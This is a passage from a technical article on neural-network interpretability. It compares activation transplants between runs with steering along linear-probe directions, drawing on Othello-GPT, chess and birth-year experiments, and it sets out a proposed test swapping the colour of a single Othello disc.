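Linear probes reconstructed both beliefs almost perfectly from the residual stream after the last layer. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one machine with the belief from another sequence, and left the belief about the other machine unchanged. The correct prediction combines one belief from each sequence, so it generally differs from the prediction for either sequence. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct one. They measured this gap by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Copying only part of the source belief gave intermediate predictions.

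Matching a whole distribution is more precise than counting changed moves, but the method did not work for every process tested. The location of the swap also matters, because a swap after the last layer would show that the output depends on the two beliefs separately, but no later layers would remain to compute anything further from them.

### Models trained on shuffled data

A small replication project from 2026 applied one kind of transplant to several worlds, using transformers with 0.27 million to 13 million parameters. Its author disclosed that AI had written most of the code. The project is best read as a pilot study, but its controls are worth copying.

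The author trained three versions of each model, one on the real sequences, one on sequences with their tokens in random order, and one on data with tokens shuffled across the whole dataset. Shuffling within a sequence keeps its contents but destroys its structure. If a transplant works equally well in all three versions, its success doesn't depend on the structure of the world.

Each transplant copied the whole residual vector from another sequence and checked whether the model then behaved as if it were in that sequence's state:

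| World | State | Effect of the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Board | +0.296 at layer 3 |
| Bach | Voice-leading, how each part moves from note to note | +0.889 at layer 2 |
| Bach | Beat in the measure | Smaller than a random control |
| Flight data | Climb, cruise or descent | +0.47 |
| City routes | Area of the map | +0.94 |

The write-up reports these effects as gains over a baseline but doesn't define the score precisely, so their sizes are hard to compare between rows.

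For flights, the effect was +0.31 in the model trained on sequences in random order and zero after the full shuffle. About two thirds of the original effect therefore remained without any information about order. A model can apparently produce much of the effect by learning which altitudes and speeds occur in the same flight.

The city result is the least convincing, although it looks the strongest. About 0.74 of the 0.94 was already present in the embedding table, where a transplant only replaces one place name with another, so at most 0.20 can come from anything the layers computed. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a world model should not count as learned if an equally simple function could read it from the input data. They point out that statistics about which words occur together already contain some geography. The same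 should hold for statistics about which places follow each other in a route.

Routes written as turns avoid this problem. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a model of Manhattan taxi rides that receives an origin, a destination and then directions such as "N" or "SW". No token names the taxi's current intersection, so the model has to work it out. When they shifted the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next move led to the destination in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. They made this edit using a direction in activation space rather than activations from a source run.

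The negative result for musical beats is useful because a probe also found almost no trace of the beat (+0.006 over an untrained model). This fits the author's proposal that a model keeps a fact only if it needs the fact to predict the next token. But the author had also predicted, before training, that models would not keep the starting cell of a maze or a running count in web-server logs, and probes could read both. The beat result therefore doesn't establish a general rule.

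The Othello result shows even less about individual squares. The model's predicted move was legal only 82.2% of the time, and copying the whole vector transfers the last move and the list of legal moves along with the board.

### The missing Othello test

No published study appears to have swapped the colour of a single Othello disc between two games by copying a subspace. The causal evidence about single squares comes from probe-guided edits, which were used in both *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the paper that introduced the move-predicting transformer Othello-GPT, and *MetaOthello* (2026). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) compares the model's predictions with all the legal moves on the edited board. That comparison is also the right way to score a swap, but the paper takes the edited values from a probe instead of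 a second game.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, came closer to a transplant. They took two possible next moves, ran the model on one of them and edited its activations to match the board after the other. They then compared its predictions with those from a real run on the other move. They used the real run only for this comparison and copied no activations from it. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probes were close to their most accurate there.

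One early, informal exploration copied activations between two Othello games. Finding two games with similar boards proved too hard, so the games differed only in the last of 30 moves. This difference made one square illegal as a next move. Copying the activation of a single neuron in layer 5 recovered about 75% of the change in that square's score. Because the last move differed, the neuron could have carried information about the move, the resulting board or both.

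The e5 pair removes that obstacle, since its two games end with the same token and differ only in the colour of one disc. The test could run as follows:

1. **Choose a model trained on random legal games.** *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a model trained on championship games accepts a next move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Such a model has no single record of the board to transplant. Null pairs would reveal this before any training of a subspace.
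2. **Choose the site.** The residual stream at the last token, in the middle layers, is the natural place to start, given where the edits of Hazineh and colleagues worked.
3. **Train a subspace for the colour of e5.** Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally trains towards one correct answer, but here several moves are legal. A model trained on random play should give them roughly equal probabilities, so the target can be an equal share for each move that the rules allow after the swap.
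4. **Test on new games.** These should include games in which the disc on e5 affects different moves from those in training.

Take game A (f5 f4 d3 f6 g4) as the base and game C (f5 f6 c4 f4 g4) as the source. A swap of e5 alone should add e3 and g3 to White's five legal moves, so each move's probability should fall from about 20% to about 14%. The other outcomes would have different explanations:

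| White's legal moves after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| c2, c3, c5, e3, f3, g3, h3 | The swap moved the colour of e5 |
| c3, c5, d3, e3, f3, g3, h3 | It moved the whole board or the finished list of moves |
| c2, c3, c5, e3, f3, h3 | It moved something about the move e3, not the disc on e5 |
| c2, c3, c5, f3, h3 | It had no effect |

The first row would be good evidence for a separate record of e5, especially if the reverse swap removed e3 and g3 from a game where they are legal. Without that check, a subspace that only raises the scores of those two moves could produce the same result.

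The swap should move a disc's ownership, meaning whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes could read ownership with up to 99.5% accuracy, but colour with only about 75%. Game A can test this directly. The disc on e5 is black after both the fourth and fifth moves, but it is Black's turn after the fourth and White's after the fifth. Suppose the experimenter copies the e5 subspace from the fourth token to the fifth. If the subspace holds colour, nothing should change. If it holds ownership, the model should now treat the disc as White's, and treat e3 and g3 as legal moves.

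No effect would be the hardest outcome to interpret. Later layers might recompute the disc's owner from the list of moves and undo the swap. *MetaOthello* makes its edits in every layer, which would counter this but risks changing too much. The experimenter could repeat the swap in several consecutive layers and copy the whole vector at the same site for comparison. If copying the whole vector changes the legal moves as predicted but copying a subspace for e5 never does, the model may store the board in units other than squares, as the Sudoku model does.

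## How transplants differ from steering along a probe direction

Since 2022, researchers have changed how a model represents single Othello discs without copying activations from a second game. They train a probe to read the board from the model's activations, then push the activations in the direction the probe associates with a different board. This steering can look almost identical to a swap along one direction, but the new value doesn't come from another run, which affects what we can conclude when it works.

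### Editing a board with a probe

The first such edits appeared in *Emergent World Representations*. Its probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong in every layer, so the researchers used a small two-layer network instead, whose error rate fell to 1.7%. To change the colour of a disc, they ran the model up to layer 4 and adjusted the activation at the last move in small steps,

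x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α is the step size and L is a loss that falls as the probe's reading gets closer to the desired board. They then let the model compute the next layer, adjusted the result in the same way, and continued to the last layer. They expected a single edit to fail because later layers still draw on activations from before the edit. In one example, the disc did return to its original colour in the layer after the first edit, and it stayed flipped only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

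On 1,000 positions reachable through legal play, the edits reduced the average number of errors in the set of predicted moves from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach, they reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead used linear probes for ownership, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", which were up to 99.6% accurate. This made the edit much simpler, because adding one vector to the residual stream in each layer could flip a disc. The table shows the average number of errors.

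| Edit | None | Gradient steps | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The predictions changed only if the edit covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that older information about the board remains in the residual stream, or that later layers undo the edit. They also found that late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board becomes readable, so it may have another way to find them. Edits in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model uses only the board.

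These results came from a model trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, written out as text and read one character at a time. Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The text of the game stayed the same. A successful edit should make the model choose moves that are legal without the piece:

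| Model | Legal moves on the new board, no edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% |

The rates without an edit are low partly by design, since the deleted piece is always one that the model would otherwise have moved. The edits also had side effects. In one position, deleting the pawn on c2 made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct.

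### Extensions from 2026

*MetaOthello* applies the same kind of edit to models that learned two games at once. One variant of Othello flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and another removes trapped discs from the board. In both variants, board edits made with a probe trained on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as edits made with the variant's own probe. This was true for the disc-removing variant even though the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means identical.

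These edits add a vector in all eight layers at once. The researchers had not fully tuned the strength of the edits and warn that it may be too high. The changes can accumulate across layers, and a large change might work even along an imprecise direction. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a shared record than a successful swap in a single layer would be.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, the probe has a more elaborate form. An ordinary set of linear probes has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state. The new probe instead learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and converts the activation into a matrix B that links them. Its score for state c on square s is

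score = r_sᵀ B f_c.

To flip a disc, the edit replaces the old pair of square and state with the new one, which changes B by r_s(f_new − f_old)ᵀ. This change is then converted back into a direction in the model's activations and added in every layer at the last move. Errors fell almost to zero, even when several edits were combined. Ordinary linear probes did equally well, so the new probe's main advantage is that it shows how the directions relate to each other. The paper does not claim that the model stores squares and states separately.

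### The algebra

If w is a direction of length one and a is a number, steering gives

h′ = h + a w.

A swap along the same direction gives

h′ = h_base + w (w · (h_source − h_base)).

The product w · (h_source − h_base) is a single number, the gap between the two runs along w. Steering the base activation with the coefficient a set to this gap therefore gives the same result as the swap.

Suppose w = (1, 0), the base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (−1, 3). Replacing the base's component along w with the source's gives (−1, 1). Steering, which adds aw to the base, gives the same result when a = −3, because the source's value along w is 3 lower than the base's. Steering with a = −5 gives (−3, 1), whose value along w occurred in neither run.

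If the base is (0, 4) instead, the swap from the same source gives (−1, 4), the same result as steering with a = −1. Steering with a = −3 would give (−3, 4). So a swap from one source moves every base to the same value along w, while steering at a fixed strength moves every base by the same distance.

Some edits fall between steering and transplanting. Karvonen tried adjusting the strength for each position so that the probe's score for the deleted piece was always −10. Like a transplant, this sets the final value, but Karvonen chose −10 by tuning rather than taking it from another game. It worked slightly worse than using the same strength for every position.

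The two methods differ in five main ways:

| | Swap | Steering along a probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Where the new value comes from | The source run | The experimenter |
| What sets the strength | The gap between the two runs | Tuning |
| How the direction is chosen | Often for its effect on the output, as in distributed alignment search (DAS) | For reading the variable |
| What a success supports | The model's own values carry the variable, and later layers use them | Later layers respond to this direction as if the variable had changed |
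| What it needs | A suitable source input | Labelled activations to train the probe |

### The strength of a push

Tuning the strength of steering can make it look more reliable than it would be in practice. When Karvonen searched for a strength separately for each move, about 98% of the moves were legal, compared with 92.0% for the best fixed strength. But Karvonen chose each strength by checking whether the move was legal, so 98% is an upper bound. The study of tensor-product probes similarly tried ten strengths for every disc in every test game. Its low error counts therefore show that a suitable strength exists, but not that an experimenter could have picked it in advance.

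A swap has no strength to tune, although the experimenter still chooses the layer and may train the subspace. Before steering, measuring how far apart activations from real games usually are along the probe direction w is useful. If the gap is about 2 and the prediction changes only at a steering strength of a = 10, the edit relies on values far outside the normal range. It may still reveal something about the later layers, but it doesn't explain how the model distinguishes the two boards in ordinary play.

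A fair comparison of directions has to hold side effects constant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much pushing along each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, then compared the directions at strengths that caused equal change. Without this matching, a direction could seem more effective only because the push along it was larger.

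### The best direction for reading may be useless for a swap

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested probe directions using swaps. They gave Llama-2-7B a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit was the decade of birth. At the end of the name, they copied the activation's component along a single direction from one prompt to another, for example from somebody born in the 1980s to somebody born in the 1920s. If the direction carries the birth year, the predicted decade should change to the source's, which in this example is the 1980s.

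They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (which penalises large weights) and a direction learned by DAS. The second column below gives the share of the variation in birth years that a linear readout does not explain. The third gives the root-mean-square distance between the decade predicted after the swap and the source's decade.

| Direction | Birth-year variation unexplained | Error after the swap |
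|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | 3.7 decades |
| Least squares | 7% | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge | 25% | 2.7 decades |
| DAS | 69% | 2.5 decades |

Steering along the direction of the probe that reads the birth year best has no more effect than leaving the activation alone. Part of the probe's apparent accuracy is overfitting, because it has 4,096 weights and the researchers scored it on the same 8,000 names they used to fit it. Steering along the best direction for changing the answer still misses by 2.5 decades, so a single direction at this site moves only part of the birth year.

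The reason for the difference is in how a probe sets its weights. A ridge probe gives each principal component of the activations the weight

weight = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the birth year, v is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Least squares is the case λ = 0. Suppose one component really carries the year, with c = 1 and v = 10. Another hardly varies and has a tiny covariance by chance, with c = 0.0001 and v = 0.0001. Least squares gives the first a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1, so the probe's direction points mostly along noise. With λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000, as in the ridge probe above, the weights become 0.09 and 0.00008.

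More data doesn't always solve this. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, using every possible sequence of up to eight symbols so that there was no sampling noise. The least-squares probe predicted the state of the process almost perfectly, but its directions were still nearly at right angles to those that DAS found.

When activations hardly vary along a probe direction, a swap along it fails because the base and source values are nearly the same. Steering can still push the activation far in that direction, and might have an effect that no natural difference between inputs produces.

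Sadeghi and Becker found a similar conflict for steering. They compared directions ranging from the one that best separates two groups of texts to the difference between the groups' average activations. Steering worked better with directions closer to the average difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment rather than facts about a described world, but the same mathematics applies. For a variable with two values, a ridge probe with a very large penalty also points along the average difference.

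*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports cases in which adding a probe's direction at one site had no effect at any tested strength, although the probe could read the variable. A failed steering experiment with a single probe is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

### Swaps can also create unnatural activations

A swap takes every value from a real run, but it can still combine values that never occur together. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), swapping the first number gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that the only convex regions that always avoid this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

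They then measured how far edited activations lie from natural ones that should hold the same values. They tested average-difference edits of binding tags, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and Boundless DAS on the price task. All three differed from the natural activations by more than the natural baseline. Because the tasks differed, the results don't show whether steering or swapping causes more divergence.

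Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, but it can also produce the right answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network with three hidden units chooses class A if the units sum to more than zero. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative, as it does for all four natural inputs. To turn a class-B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A, they add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which that unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero. The network chooses class A as predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

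An unnatural activation may also cause problems only in some contexts, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing an edit in several. They also trained swaps to stay close to natural activations, by penalising each swapped activation's distance from the average of the natural activations that hold the intended combination of values. In a small artificial task, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed above 99%. Swaps trained this way also transferred better to classes not seen in training. The penalty lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

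### Where steering does better

Experimenters sometimes want to test an unnatural state. In their proposed definition of a world model, Li and colleagues recommend checking causal claims on activations that no input produces. If a model applies the rules of Othello to its internal board, it should also apply them to a board that could never arise in play. Othello-GPT's low error counts on unreachable boards are good evidence that it does, and a swap between two matched games could not have provided this evidence.

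Erasing a disc is another example. Games of equal length normally have the same number of discs, so a matched source game can't have the base's board with one disc missing. A subspace swap could copy an empty square from a game in which nobody has played there, but only if the subspace encodes that square alone, which the experimenter may not yet know. Steering has limits here too, because the four centre squares are never empty, so a probe has no examples of that state to learn from.

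Steering also makes it easy to test many changes to one position. After 20 moves without a pass, an Othello board has 24 discs, and an experimenter with a trained probe can flip each in turn without searching for 24 source games. *Emergent World Representations* used this method to map which squares affect a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that make the move legal. In a model trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy.

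### Which method to use

A swap is the better test of whether a model uses the values it computes from ordinary inputs. Steering is better for testing how later layers would respond to a state that no available input describes, or for screening many squares before running swaps on the most important ones. It is also the practical choice for controlling a model in use, since there is usually no source run to copy from.

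A hybrid of the two methods takes the direction from a probe and the value from a source run. The Sudoku swap from the previous section does this along three probe directions, and the birth-year swaps of Emneby and colleagues also use the hybrid method. Because it needs no training on the model's outputs, it is less likely than DAS to find a direction that produces the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. That advantage shrinks if the experimenter chooses the ridge penalty by its effect on the output, as Emneby and colleagues recommend, so the final test needs input pairs that weren't used to choose the penalty.

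For the disc on e5, the experimenter could subtract the probe's "yours" direction from its "mine" direction, scale the result to length one and call it w. The swap would copy the component along w from game C into game A at the last token, and the predicted moves are the same as for a learned subspace. If nothing changes, a DAS swap at the same site can help explain why. If the DAS swap works on new games and passes the usual controls, the probe probably found the wrong direction. If swapping the whole vector also fails, the choice of site is more likely the problem.
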